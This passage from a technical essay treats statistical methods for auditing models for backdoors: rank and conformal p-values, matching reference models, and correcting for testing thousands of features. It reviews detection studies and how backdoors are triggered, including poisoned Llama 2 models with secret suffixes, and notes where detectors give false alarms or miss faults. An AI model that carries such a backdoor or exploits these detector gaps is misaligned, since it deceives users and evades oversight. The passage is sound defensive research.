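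In the running example, suppose the 19 reference scores have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The suspect's score of 7.1 then has a z of 2.42, which gives a p-value of 0.008 under a normal distribution. Crawford and Howell's test gives 0.015, and the rank gives 0.05. The difference between 0.015 and 0.05 comes from assuming that clean scores are normal far out in the tail, which 19 scores are too few to test well.

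A brain imaging study measured how often false positives occur when the assumption fails. *When the single matters more than the group* (Scarpazza, Sartori and colleagues, 2013) compared single healthy people with groups of 16 healthy controls using voxel-based morphometry, which compares the amount of grey matter at each point in the brain. The study used a standard t-test and a correction that should have kept the chance of any false positive in the whole brain at 5%. At least one region came out as significantly enlarged in up to 93.5% of the healthy individuals, and as significantly reduced in up to 71%.

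Using more controls reduced false positives, but not enough. In a follow-up with 100 controls, *When the Single Matters more than the Group (II)*, Scarpazza, Nichols and colleagues (2016) still found false-positive rates of 48% and 51% for increases in two datasets, and 31% and 27% for decreases. When they reanalysed the same people against the same controls with a permutation test using the 101 possible relabellings, the average rates fell to between 3.6% and 6.3%.

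A t-test works fairly well on non-normal data when it compares two groups of equal size, because averaging over many people makes the group means nearly normal. There is no such averaging when one group has a single member. *Restoring statistical validity in group analyses of motion‐corrupted MRI data* reports that the false-positive rate for single voxels in grey matter was 86% with two images in the smaller group, 51% with five, 20% with ten and 5% with 60. The problem also affects medical research. In *Voxel‐based magnetic resonance image postprocessing in epilepsy*, a nominal 5% threshold flagged between 10% and 68% of healthy controls, depending on the type of brain map.

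Auditors who compare one suspect model with a set of reference models face the same problem as these researchers, because nobody has shown that feature activations are closer to normally distributed than grey matter measurements are. The rank p-value doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it needs more reference models. Scarpazza and colleagues point out that the smallest possible p-value with 16 controls would have been 1/17, or 0.059, and that a hospital may find it hard to scan 100 healthy people.

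### The Certified Backdoor Detector

In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) applied conformal p-values to whole models. Their Certified Backdoor Detector is for image classifiers, and the models are tiny by current standards, but few other studies have described a detector's false-alarm guarantee in enough detail to check it.

The test statistic relies on the idea that a trigger which changes an image only slightly brings every image close to the attacker's target class. For each of K classes, the detector takes one image that the model assigns to that class, makes 1,024 copies of it with random noise added, and records how often the model chooses each class. It averages the K sets of frequencies and takes the largest entry, which Xiang and colleagues call the local dominant probability. In a clean model with four classes, noisy copies mostly stay in their own class, so each class gets about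 a quarter of the total and the statistic is near 0.25. If noise pushed 40% of the copies from each of the other three classes into class 4, and all of class 4's own copies stayed there, the statistic would be (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55.

For references, the defender trains shadow models, which are clean models with the same architecture as the suspect. Xiang and colleagues assume that the defender has only a small set of clean images to train them on. They used 100 shadow models on each of three datasets (traffic signs, house numbers and the everyday objects of CIFAR-10) and 50 on the fourth, TinyImageNet. Poorly trained shadow models sometimes score very high, so the method can discard the m highest of the N reference scores. The p-value is

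q = 1 − (1 + min(number of references scoring below the suspect, N − m)) / (N − m + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm if q is at or below the chosen level.

At the 5% level, with the settings that gave the most guaranteed detections, the detector caught 100%, 100%, 98% and 72% of one family of backdoors on the four datasets. It falsely flagged 0%, 0%, 6% and 10% of the 50 clean models for each dataset.

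The formula raises alarms more easily than the rank p-value does. When m is 0, q equals the number of references scoring at or above the suspect, divided by N + 1. The numerator omits the 1 that should count the suspect, so a suspect that scores above every reference gets a p-value of zero. With 19 references, a suspect in second place gets 1/20, which also triggers an alarm at the 0.05 level. If the suspect and references were exchangeable, the detector would flag both first and second place, or 10% of clean models. With 100 references the error is small, and the expected rate is 6/101, or 5.9%.

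Discarding high reference scores matters more. With 20 references and the top four removed, a suspect only needs to score higher than the remaining 16, so it triggers an alarm if it ranks in the top five of all 21 models. Under exchangeability, this would happen to 24% of clean models. With 100 references and the top 20 removed, the expected rate is 25%.

Xiang and colleagues address this by replacing exchangeability with the assumption that, for every threshold, a shadow model's score is at least as likely to exceed it as the score of a clean model of the kind under inspection. They expect shadow models to score higher because they were trained on little data. The shadow scores then make the threshold for flagging a model too high, and removing a few of the highest scores lowers it. To support the assumption, they show that the shadow scores were visibly higher on all four datasets. They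 also prove, for a simplified two-class classifier, that the statistic grows as the decision boundary moves away from its best position.

It is reasonable to want a one-sided assumption like this, because an auditor can often guess which way imperfect references will err. But the evidence for it comes from comparing shadow models with well-trained clean models, which Xiang and colleagues assume the defender doesn't have, so a defender working on a new task has to rely on the assumption without testing it.

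The margin also varied between the paper's own datasets. In a second experiment, with 100 shadow models, the detector flagged no clean traffic-sign or house-number models, even with the top 20 scores discarded. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 20% of clean models with 10 scores discarded and 25% with 20 discarded. Under exchangeability alone, the expected rates would be 15% and 25%, so the supposed bias of the shadow models gave little or no protection on CIFAR-10.

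### The average rate and the rate for one set of references

Even with a correct p-value, the 5% false alarm rate is an average over many auditors, each of whom draws a fresh set of 19 references and tests one suspect. A real auditor may use one set to test every model that arrives for a year. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that the average guarantee may be too weak for this use.

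Suppose the auditor flags any suspect that scores above all 19 references. If the references happen to score low, the threshold will be low for every later suspect. The true false-alarm rate is the share of all clean models that score above the threshold. It exceeds 10% if none of the references came from the top-scoring tenth of clean models, which has probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. It exceeds the nominal 5% with probability 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. These calculations assume that the references are independent draws from the same distribution as the suspect, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

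With more references, the auditor can flag a suspect even when some of them score higher. If the threshold is the kth highest of n reference scores, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. The distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with mean k/(n + 1). Every row below has an average false-alarm rate of exactly 5%.

| References | Smallest p-value | To be flagged at 0.05, a suspect must outscore | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
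|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | all 19 | 13.5% |
| 39 | 0.025 | at least 38 | 8.8% |
| 99 | 0.01 | at least 95 | 2.5% |
| 199 | 0.005 | at least 190 | 0.4% |

Xiang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for their detector. If shadow models do tend to score higher, the false-alarm rate for a given set of trained shadow models is stochastically no larger than a Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l) variable, where l is the level times (N − m + 1), rounded down. To check the bound, they trained 300 shadow models on traffic signs, used 25, 50 or 100 of them as references, and measured the false-alarm rate on the rest, repeating this 500 times for each number of references. The rates stayed within the bound, and the highest rates fell as the number of references grew. Because the references and the tested models came from the same pool, the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not test the assumption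 that shadow models tend to score higher.

An auditor who wants to guarantee a false-alarm rate for one particular set of references can raise the threshold. Xian and colleagues do this for inputs by adding a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the share of clean inputs that must fall below the threshold, where n is the number of clean inputs and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 clean inputs and a δ of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so they can guarantee any false-alarm rate above 4.3%. With 19 clean models instead, the margin would be 31 points, and the auditor could guarantee only rates above 31%, which is useless.

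The Beta distribution gives a much better answer for small n. An auditor who flags only suspects that score above every reference needs 29 references to be 95% sure that the true false-alarm rate is at most 10%, and 59 to be 95% sure that it is at most 5%. With 59 references, the average false-alarm rate is 1/60, or 1.7%, but the test has less power because a backdoored model has to outscore 59 clean models instead of 19.

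## Which clean models are comparable with the suspect

An auditor with 59 clean reference models can state a false-alarm rate only if the suspect, supposing it is clean, is exchangeable with them. The auditor can't establish this from the 60 scores alone, because it depends on how people made the models. As a practical check, the auditor can remove the names from all 60 training records and ask whether a stranger could pick out the suspect's. If so, perhaps because only the suspect has a low learning rate, the auditor has to explain why that difference doesn't affect the audit score. Many differences don't affect it, but any that do can make a clean suspect look anomalous.

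### What has to match

Even the normal spread of scores depends on the base model. Khilar measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of clean models, then divided each distance by the median for clean models at the same place in the network. The ratios ran from 0.96 to 1.05 for fine-tunes of SmolLM2-360M, from 0.85 to 1.20 for GPT-2-medium and from 0.60 to 1.27 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, although the three base models are similar in size. A clean Qwen fine-tune whose weights moved 25% further than the median would be within the normal range for Qwen, but would look extreme to an auditor who used the range from SmolLM2.

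Harmless training data can also leave marks that look like a trigger, for example if a supplier begins every training question with "Customer query:". Khilar's experiments give some idea of the effect, because the backdoored models also learned decoys, prefixes that resemble the trigger but come with honest answers. In three training runs of one design, Khilar compared the backdoored model with a clean fine-tune that had seen no prefixes. The highest-ranked token that occurred only in decoys came 3rd, 8th and 6th out of 49,152 tokens.

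Attending to the decoys was especially useful for those models because they had to distinguish the decoys from the trigger. A control without a backdoor showed a weaker effect in the same direction. The trigger in this design was "Zenith protocol:". The token "protocol" ranked 107th in what Khilar calls an honest twin, which was apparently trained on the same prefixes with only honest answers, and 18,686th in a generic clean fine-tune.

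The subject of the training data may matter less. When Khilar estimated normal scores from clean models trained on an unrelated task, the method still recovered a trigger token in all six designs tested. This result is encouraging about power, but every suspect had a backdoor, so the test didn't measure how often the method would flag a clean suspect trained on a different task from the references.

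Suppliers choose some training settings for ordinary reasons. For example, some freeze a model's early layers to save computation, which leaves those weights identical to the base model's. Khilar found that frozen layers produce spurious extreme scores when every reference model has changed in those layers, and so excludes them from the calculation.

A difference in training length between the clean models and the suspect is easy to overlook. Khilar's clean models trained on 8 examples per fact and the backdoored ones on 12, with the same number of passes through the data. The extra training could therefore explain part of the difference in their scores, but not why the top-ranked token was a piece of the trigger. Clean models trained on 12 examples per fact would have separated the effect of the extra training from that of the backdoor.

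The references should differ only in their random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. A supplier's seed is arbitrary, so the auditor needs to measure how much scores vary from seed to seed. If the auditor trains all the references with one seed, their scores will be too similar, and a clean suspect trained with another seed may fall outside their range.

### A quarter of the learning rate

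With Khilar's detector, one unmatched setting can cause false alarms. The detector computes a token's raw score from the difference between the suspect's weights and those of one clean reference. This score mostly reflects the base model, as the 0.78 correlation between unrelated clean fine-tunes shows.

To find out what is normal for each token, Khilar takes at least five more clean fine-tunes and forms every pair, so five models give ten pairs. For each pair, the program subtracts one model's weights from the other's and scores every token on the difference, as it does for the suspect and its reference. It then converts the suspect's raw score for each token into a z-score relative to that token's scores across the clean pairs.

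A token with nearly identical scores across the pairs would have a tiny standard deviation and could get an enormous z by chance. Khilar therefore raises any standard deviation below the 20th percentile across the vocabulary to that percentile.

Using pairs makes sense because the suspect's score is also a difference between two fine-tunes. But ten pairs provide less information than ten independent models would. Each of the five models appears in four pairs, so one odd clean model affects 40% of the pairs.

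The detector's threshold is the highest z among a set of held-out clean models. This produced no false alarms as long as every clean model came from the same training recipe. Khilar then ran a test in which two of the six clean models had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The detector flagged both, which scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold.

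A model that changed less looks more suspicious, probably because the audit subtracts a reference model from it. Suppose ordinary fine-tunes all move the weights about 4 units in a shared direction, give or take half a unit. Subtracting one from another cancels most of this movement and usually leaves less than 1 unit. A clean model trained at a quarter of the rate moves only about 1 unit, so subtracting an ordinary reference leaves about 3, which is more than the difference in any of the clean pairs.

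To fix this, Khilar rescales each model's weight change to the size of the median clean model's before subtracting. In the example, this multiplies the slow model's change by four, and the shared movement cancels again. With rescaling, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged all 50 backdoored ones. Rescaling lowered the score of a backdoored model trained at twice the usual rate from 23 times the threshold to 11 times.

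Rescaling corrects the size of a weight change but not its direction, so it wouldn't help with a harmless prefix or an unfamiliar task. Six clean models is also a small sample. An auditor who doesn't know the supplier's learning rate could instead train references at a range of plausible rates. This would probably widen the spread of clean scores and reduce statistical power somewhat, but it would cover settings that change more than the size of the update.

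### Ordering a model to test the provider

Matching is easiest when the auditor decides how to train the suspect. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer of a company that trains models to order. The authority supplies the data and knows the full training recipe, and the company doesn't know it is being tested. The authority then checks whether the model it receives contains a backdoor.

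The attacker in this study plants a backdoor without a trigger pattern, by adding images of an unrelated kind to one class. An image classifier might then learn, for example, to label fruit and vegetables as "horse". The authority can't detect this by training its own copy and looking for any difference in the weights, because large training runs are rarely exactly reproducible. It needs to know how much clean copies differ from one another.

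The authority trains 14 clean models with the agreed data and recipe, varying only the random seeds. It also trains 14 models with backdoors of its own choosing. It measures the distance between two models by giving both the same images and comparing their outputs. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models.

Berta and colleagues classified each of the 28 models in turn, using the others to set the threshold. The method classified 26 of 28 correctly when the models had ordinary training on CIFAR-10 images, and all 28 when they had adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand images altered to fool it. An authority could ask for adversarial training in its order. The whole procedure takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training one model, but the authority can reuse its models for as long as the test remains secret.

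Exchangeability is more credible here than in most audits, because the base model, data, training recipe and training length are the same by agreement. Berta and colleagues don't use this when they set the threshold. They choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models flagged minus the share of clean models flagged. Under this rule, an extra percentage point of false alarms is acceptable whenever it comes with a gain of more than one percentage point in power.

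Suppose a low threshold flags all 14 backdoored models and 3 of the 14 clean ones, while a higher threshold flags 10 backdoored models and no clean ones. J is 1 − 3/14, or 0.79, at the low threshold and 10/14, or 0.71, at the higher one, so the rule picks the low threshold, with an observed false-alarm rate of 21%. If the authority had planted cruder backdoors, all 14 backdoored models might have scored above the higher threshold, and the rule would then have chosen a threshold with no false alarms among the 14 clean models. The same clean model could therefore pass or fail depending on which backdoors the authority planted for practice. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that J weighs both kinds of error equally and suggest that an authority could use another criterion instead.

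A rank p-value would control the false-alarm rate without using the backdoored models. The authority would compute the median distance of each of the 15 models, including the suspect, from the other 14, and then rank the suspect by that distance. With 14 clean models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or 0.067, so a test at the 0.05 level would need five more clean models. The backdoored models would still be useful for estimating power.

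Even then, a flag might not mean a backdoor. Berta and colleagues point out that a company that saves money by training for fewer epochs (passes through the data) than agreed could easily fail the test. They argue that this also harms customers, so detecting it isn't necessarily a flaw. That is reasonable if the authority reports only that the company didn't follow the agreed recipe, which is all the test can establish, but an accusation that the company planted a backdoor would be false.

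The method also can't test a service that relies on the provider's private data, because the authority can't train matching models. A company that suspects a test can deliver a clean model, so a pass applies only to the model tested, not to those other customers receive.

### References trained to imitate the suspect

When the supplier's recipe is unknown, an auditor can try to remove the ordinary differences between the suspect and a clean model after the fact. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai start with a public model they assume is clean. They record the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts and fine-tune the public model to reproduce those activations. The public model learns how the suspect processes everyday prompts but very little about a backdoor, because almost none of the prompts come near the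 trigger. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those where their activations still differ.

The new prompts come in 518 groups of ten, and each group has one theme. One suspect had a backdoor that makes it quote Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.74. Neither group sets off the backdoor, so the method can point an auditor towards a trigger before anyone has typed it.

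These z-scores compare each group of prompts with other groups in the same pair of models. They show that the two models disagree more about Harry Potter than about most subjects, but they don't show how much a clean suspect would disagree with its reference on whichever subject scored highest. If the group scores are normally distributed, the four highest of 518 will typically fall between about 2.5 and 3 by chance, so a score of 2.74 is not unusual.

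After a reader asked for a clean control, the researchers trained one with the same pipeline but without the poisoned examples. Its distances from the reference were well below those of the four backdoored models they had trained themselves. The four highest groups had no common theme, and their z-scores were about as high as expected for the top four of more than 500.

They then repeated the matching step with a different sample of ordinary prompts. The previously top-ranked group, on translating charged content, dropped to an insignificant score. Two more of the original four groups also fell, but a group in which users claim that another AI gave a full answer scored very high. The researchers attributed most of this to noise, but suspected that some of the persistent spikes were real effects of the harmless fine-tuning data, which consisted largely of short, stilted instructions.

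This control is reassuring about the overall size of the differences, and it helps auditors discard some false leads, because noise tends to change when they repeat the matching. But it only measures one clean model twice, and a harmless effect of the training data will persist however often they repeat the matching. Auditors can only learn how common such effects are by testing more clean models trained on varied data.

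The method also works better when the reference is closely related to the suspect. When the researchers matched a Llama 3.1 model to a Qwen2.5 suspect, the z-scores for actual triggers fell from about 7–10 to about 3–4. A distantly related reference can't be matched to the suspect as closely, so larger differences remain on ordinary prompts and the trigger stands out less. This added noise can completely hide the signal from prompts that are only near the trigger.

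A distant reference model can cause false alarms as well as weaken the signal. Two of the suspects were Llama 2 models that other researchers had poisoned so that a secret suffix makes them give harmful answers. Haselhorst and colleagues compared them with the standard Llama 2 chat model, which has the same base but separate instruction training. Requests for help with explosives, terrorism and cyberattacks ranked near the top of the differences. Some of that difference would appear between any two models that were separately taught when to refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues consider the effect too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but acknowledge that they have no formal procedure for distinguishing it from drift. Several clean models with independent refusal training would be a suitable comparison.

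### When the reference has the fault

A public model may have hidden behaviour of its own. Haselhorst and colleagues matched the base version of Qwen2.5 to its instruction-trained version and found that the two still differed sharply on politically sensitive topics concerning China, with a z-score of 5.01. The same comparison between two versions of Llama 2 showed no such sharp difference. They conclude that something in Qwen's later training caused the difference, but they do not claim that anyone introduced it deliberately.

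Suppose an auditor compares a suspect that doesn't censor these topics with a reference model that does. Their activations differ on exactly the prompts about these topics, so the auditor flags the clean suspect even though the fault is in the reference. If both models censor the topics, the difference cancels and the auditor misses the censorship.

An auditor can avoid false alarms caused by one odd reference by using several references from different developers and reporting a difference only when it appears against all of them. But this rule can also hide a real fault. If the suspect censors a topic and two of five references do too, only three comparisons show a difference, and the auditor discards the finding. If every reference shares the suspect's behaviour, perhaps because their developers all trained on similar web data, no comparison will reveal it.

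The effect of contamination on a rank p-value depends on the test statistic. If a high score means more censorship, one censoring model among 19 references can push a censoring suspect into second place, with a p-value of 0.10. This reduces the test's power but doesn't add false alarms. If the statistic is the distance from the typical reference, and most of the references censor, the test flags an uncensored suspect as the outlier.

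Auditors can avoid some of this by training their own references, because they then know what they added to the base model, though not what it already contained. The test can therefore detect something unusual about the suspect's fine-tuning, but not a fault that the suspect and all its references inherited from the base.

### Nineteen seeds of one recipe

Nineteen reference models trained with one recipe and different seeds are a good comparison only for a suspect trained with the same recipe. An auditor who trains references will be tempted to produce them this way because it requires no new decisions.

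Suppose clean scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 between recipes and 0.3 between seeds of one recipe, and both kinds of variation are normally distributed. If all 19 references come from one recipe, their scores will cluster around that recipe's average, while the score of a clean suspect from another recipe will vary around a different average. The suspect will then outscore all 19 references about 35% of the time, although the nominal false alarm rate is 5%. Training more seeds of the same recipe doesn't help, because with 99 references and the same nominal rate, the true rate would be about 37%. If the 19 references came from 19 different recipes, the true rate would be 5%, provided that the suspect's recipe is of the same general kind.

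Dependence among the references is a problem only when they have something in common that the suspect lacks.

Brain researchers have the same problem with families, since siblings have more similar brains than strangers do. They handle it by grouping observations they treat as related into exchangeability blocks. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes two basic schemes. Within-block permutation shuffles observations only inside their own block, for example by swapping the labels of two brothers. Whole-block permutation swaps entire blocks, such as two families, and keeps the order inside each one.

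*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) combines the two schemes, so that blocks can contain smaller blocks. The researcher only has to record how the people are related, not estimate how strongly siblings resemble each other. The program then uses only rearrangements that preserve these relationships. For example, a family of three can't trade places with a family of four, nor an identical twin with an ordinary sibling.

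In simulations of nine families of four, with strong family resemblance, ordinary shuffling gave false positives 10.4% of the time at a nominal rate of 5%, while restricted shuffling gave 5.0%. Ordinary shuffling was inaccurate only when family affected both the measurement and the characteristic researchers were testing it against. Comparing the suspect with the 19 seeds fails in the same way, because the recipe affects the score and also determines which model is the suspect.

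Winkler and colleagues then looked for links between body size and the cortex in about 500 people from the Human Connectome Project, many of them twins or siblings. With ordinary shuffling, four small regions were significant after correction for searching the whole brain, but none remained significant with restricted shuffling. Earlier studies hadn't reported these regions, and Winkler and colleagues consider them probable false positives.

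Restricted shuffling usually reduces power somewhat because it allows fewer permutations. For 18 people in five families, the number of permutations dropped from about 6 × 10¹⁵ to 1,536, and power fell from 48% to 32%. With the 518 people in the Connectome data, power fell only from 49.6% to 48.4%. Audits usually resemble the small example, as the table shows for a single suspect.

| References the auditor has | Suspect's recipe | Usable for ranking | Smallest p-value |
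|---|---|---|---|
| 19 seeds of one recipe | The same one | 19 | 0.05 |
| 19 recipes, one seed each | Another of the same general kind | 19 | 0.05 |
| 4 recipes, five seeds each | One of the four | 5 | 0.17 |
| 4 recipes, five seeds each | Another of the same general kind | 4 | 0.20 |

In the third row, the auditor compares the suspect only with the five seeds of its own recipe. In the last row, each recipe counts as one observation, so the auditor picks one seed from each in advance. Twenty models grouped this way provide less evidence than 19 well-chosen ones. Whole-block permutation becomes useful when a supplier delivers several models. If the supplier under audit and 19 clean suppliers each deliver three models, the auditor can average each supplier's three scores and rank the averages. The p-value for the supplier as a whole can then be as low as 0.05.

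### Models with no clean twin

All of this assumes that someone can make more models like the suspect. A frontier model comes from a single, extremely expensive training run on data the developer keeps private, and nobody is going to repeat that run 19 times for an audit.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in a related field in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. Membership inference is a way to infer from a model's behaviour whether particular data was in its training set. Authors and publishers would like to use it in copyright lawsuits, but to be convincing, they need to show that the test would rarely flag a model that hadn't trained on their data.

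Zhang and colleagues define a comparable clean model through a thought experiment. A developer collects a dataset that includes a certain article, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer removed it. The false-alarm rate is the probability, over repeated training runs without the article, that the test flags the model as trained on it. An outsider can't estimate this probability, because the rest of the data is secret and retraining costs too much.

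Researchers often substitute something they can measure, such as how the same model responds to articles published after its training ended. Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show how badly this can fail. Suppose that a model trained without the disputed article has a 50% chance of predicting it perfectly, with a loss (prediction error) of 0, and otherwise has a loss of 1. On every other unseen article, its loss is 1. Anyone who accuses the developer when the loss is below 0.5 will accuse an innocent developer half the time. But an outsider who checks this test on other unseen articles will find no errors and report a false-alarm rate of zero, because testing one fixed model doesn't show what would have happened in other training runs.

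They accept that such tests are valid in the laboratory, where researchers control the data and can train models with and without it. But they reject applying an error rate measured there to a production model, because the laboratory models aren't samples from the production model's null hypothesis.

The objection also applies to audits of frontier models, and it is stronger for some hidden aims. When an attacker has added poisoned documents, the clean twin is at least easy to define as the same training run without them. But if a model developed an aim through ordinary training on rewards, there may be no particular item to remove, and the auditor would have to decide which other way of training the model counts as normal before estimating anything.

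A laboratory could afford to train 19 smaller replicas with the same recipe, and it would know exactly how it made them. They would give an exact test for a suspect of the same size, but applying the result to a larger suspect requires an assumption about how clean scores change with scale. Khilar cites a study of backdoored adapters (small sets of added weights) in which a detector had an AUROC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and its thresholds didn't transfer. Training replicas at several sizes could show whether clean scores drift as models grow. If they do, the auditor can extrapolate, but ranking the suspect against the replicas doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate when none of them is the suspect's size.

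Earlier checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, match the suspect in size, data and recipe. But they aren't comparable with it, because they come in a fixed order. If a score rises steadily during ordinary training, the final model of every clean run will outscore 19 earlier checkpoints and get a p-value of 0.05. A valid p-value would require treating each whole training run as one block, and there is only one run. The checkpoints may not be clean either. In the experiments of Haselhorst and colleagues, the signal from a backdoor passed their 5% line within the first few dozen steps of training, while the backdoor was still unreliable. An auditor can use checkpoints to find when a score changed suddenly, and then ask the developer what happened at that point.

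The most defensible reply is to make a weaker claim that has a null distribution. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could hide a random nine-digit number in each article. If a model never trained on the article, its ranking of the billion possible numbers doesn't depend on which one was hidden. The chance that the hidden number is among the model's top k is therefore at most k in a billion, whatever the model's size or training. The same reasoning applies to phrases planted in a benchmark, and it requires that the hidden number doesn't influence other pages that the model might train on.

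Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim extracts as proof that a model was trained on a text. If a short prompt makes a model recite several sentences of an article, chance is so unlikely that there is no need to retrain the model without the article for comparison. The closest equivalent in an audit is a recovered trigger that reliably produces the misbehaviour.

Another weaker claim is that the last stage of training went as documented. A developer can't repeat a frontier model's pretraining, but it may be able to repeat a short final fine-tuning run 19 times from the same checkpoint, with the documented data and new seeds. These 19 models would be credible references for testing that claim. The test would miss anything that entered the model before that checkpoint, because it would be present in the suspect and all 19 references.

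## Testing thousands of features at once

Each p-value so far has tested one number per model, chosen in advance. But a sparse autoencoder gives the auditor 16,384 numbers per model, and an auditor who doesn't know what was planted will want to check all of them. Brain researchers search tens of thousands of voxels at a time, and their standard warning about this is a study in which a dead salmon's scan appeared to show brain activity when the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests.

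In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person felt. According to their journal article of the same title, they showed it 48 photographs in 12 ten-second blocks, each followed by 12 seconds of rest, while the scanner recorded 140 images. For every voxel, they then tested whether the signal was stronger during the photographs than during rest.

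The researchers counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 qualified. One cluster was in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one was in its spinal column. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels qualified, even after they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

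With 8,064 tests and a threshold of 0.001, about eight voxels will pass by chance. Requiring three adjacent voxels to pass doesn't help much, because the software blurs neighbouring voxels together, so false positives tend to cluster. Every major software package already included corrections for multiple tests, yet Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* hadn't used one. Tests on neural networks produce similar false positives. Méloux and colleagues found "significant" correlations with the sentiment of film reviews in a BERT with random weights, and don't expect them to remain significant after correction.

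### Three error rates

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 features of a model, and a backdoor has altered 100 of them. The test flags 81 of the altered features and 9 of the 900 unaltered ones. The per-test error rate is 9 in 900, or 1%. Of the 90 flags, 9 are false alarms, or 10%, and the false discovery rate is the average of this share over repeated audits. The familywise error rate is the probability that an audit produces at least one false alarm, so this audit would count as a familywise error even if it had produced only one.

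If the suspect is clean, every flag is false. The false discovery rate then equals the familywise error rate, because in any audit that raises flags, 100% of them are false. The two rates differ only when some features really are unusual.

In the running example, a clean suspect will on average outscore all 19 references on one feature in 20, or about 819 of the 16,384. Correlation between features doesn't change this average, but it makes the count vary more, so one clean suspect might outscore them all on 200 features and another on 3,000.

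The simplest way to control the familywise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. It works because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The auditor would test each feature at a threshold of 0.05/16,384, or about 3 in a million. With rank p-values, the auditor would then need at least 327,679 references for any feature to be significant.

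### The largest score in each model

Brain researchers usually avoid this problem with a method that Nichols and Holmes explained in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002). *Accelerating Permutation Testing in Voxel-wise Analysis through Subspace Tracking* (Gutierrez-Barragan, Ithapu and colleagues, 2017) presents it as an algorithm for comparing two groups, such as patients and healthy people. The algorithm shuffles the group labels thousands of times. After each shuffle, it computes a statistic for every voxel and keeps only the largest. The kept values form the null distribution of the maximum statistic.

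A voxel's corrected p-value is the share of these maxima that equal or exceed its statistic. In *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling*, the matching threshold for N labellings (including the real one) and a level of a is the maximum ranked ⌊aN⌋ + 1 from the top, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 labellings and a level of 0.05, a voxel has to exceed the 51st highest maximum. Recording the maximum is right because a familywise error occurs if and only if the largest statistic crosses the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* notes.

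An auditor with one suspect and 19 references can adapt the method as follows.

1. For each feature, express each model's score as a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation of the other 19 models. The suspect gets the same treatment as everyone else.
2. Keep each model's largest z-score over all 16,384 features.
3. Rank the suspect's largest score among the 20, and divide the rank by 20.

With only 20 possible labellings, the threshold is the second-highest of the 20 maximum scores, so the suspect exceeds it only if its maximum is the highest. If the references' maximums range from 4.6 to 6.3 and the suspect's is 7.5, the p-value is 0.05 and the auditor can flag the model.

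Nineteen reference models are enough for any number of features, because the auditor reduces each model to a single number before ranking the models. A clean suspect is as likely as any other model to have the largest number.

Searching all the features still lowers the test's power. Suppose the features are independent and their scores are normally distributed. A typical clean model's largest z-score would be about 5.2, and the largest among 19 clean models would be about 6.4. The suspect scored 7.1 on the feature that the auditor chose beforehand, which is a z-score of only 2.42. A clean model would exceed that z-score on roughly 250 of its 16,384 features. To stand out in a search of all the features, the suspect would have needed a score of about 12 on the chosen feature.

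An auditor can easily get step 1 wrong by using the mean and standard deviation of the 19 references for all 20 models. No reference's z-score could then exceed 4.13, while the suspect's would have no limit. With independent, normally distributed features, a clean suspect would come first more than 99% of the time. Using the mean and standard deviation of all 20 models avoids this problem, because it ranks them in the same order as the leave-one-out version.

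The clean models' maxima already reflect any correlation between features, so the auditor doesn't need to know how the features are correlated. Suppose many are near copies, so that 16,384 features behave like 256 distinct ones. Each clean model then has fewer independent chances to produce an extreme score, which lowers the maxima and the threshold. If scores were normal with a known mean and spread, the threshold for a 5% familywise error rate would be a z-score of 4.5 for 16,384 independent features and 3.5 for 256. Bonferroni would still divide the error rate by 16,384. It remains valid with correlated features, as Bennett and colleagues point out, but is stricter than necessary.

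A maximum has to be compared with other maxima, but some backdoor detectors don't do this. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on winning entries in the Rayan AI Contest, describes one such detector for image classifiers. It finds a maximal confidence score for each class, sets the highest aside, and fits an exponential distribution to the others. It then computes the highest score's p-value as if it were an ordinary draw from that distribution, and calls the model backdoored if the p-value is below 0.08. With ten independent classes, this test would flag a clean model 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, of the time, even if the fitted distribution were exactly right. The cutoff may still have separated the contest's clean and backdoored models well, but 0.08 isn't the false-alarm rate. The exponent in Li and colleagues' p-value prevents this error.

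### Naming the anomalous feature

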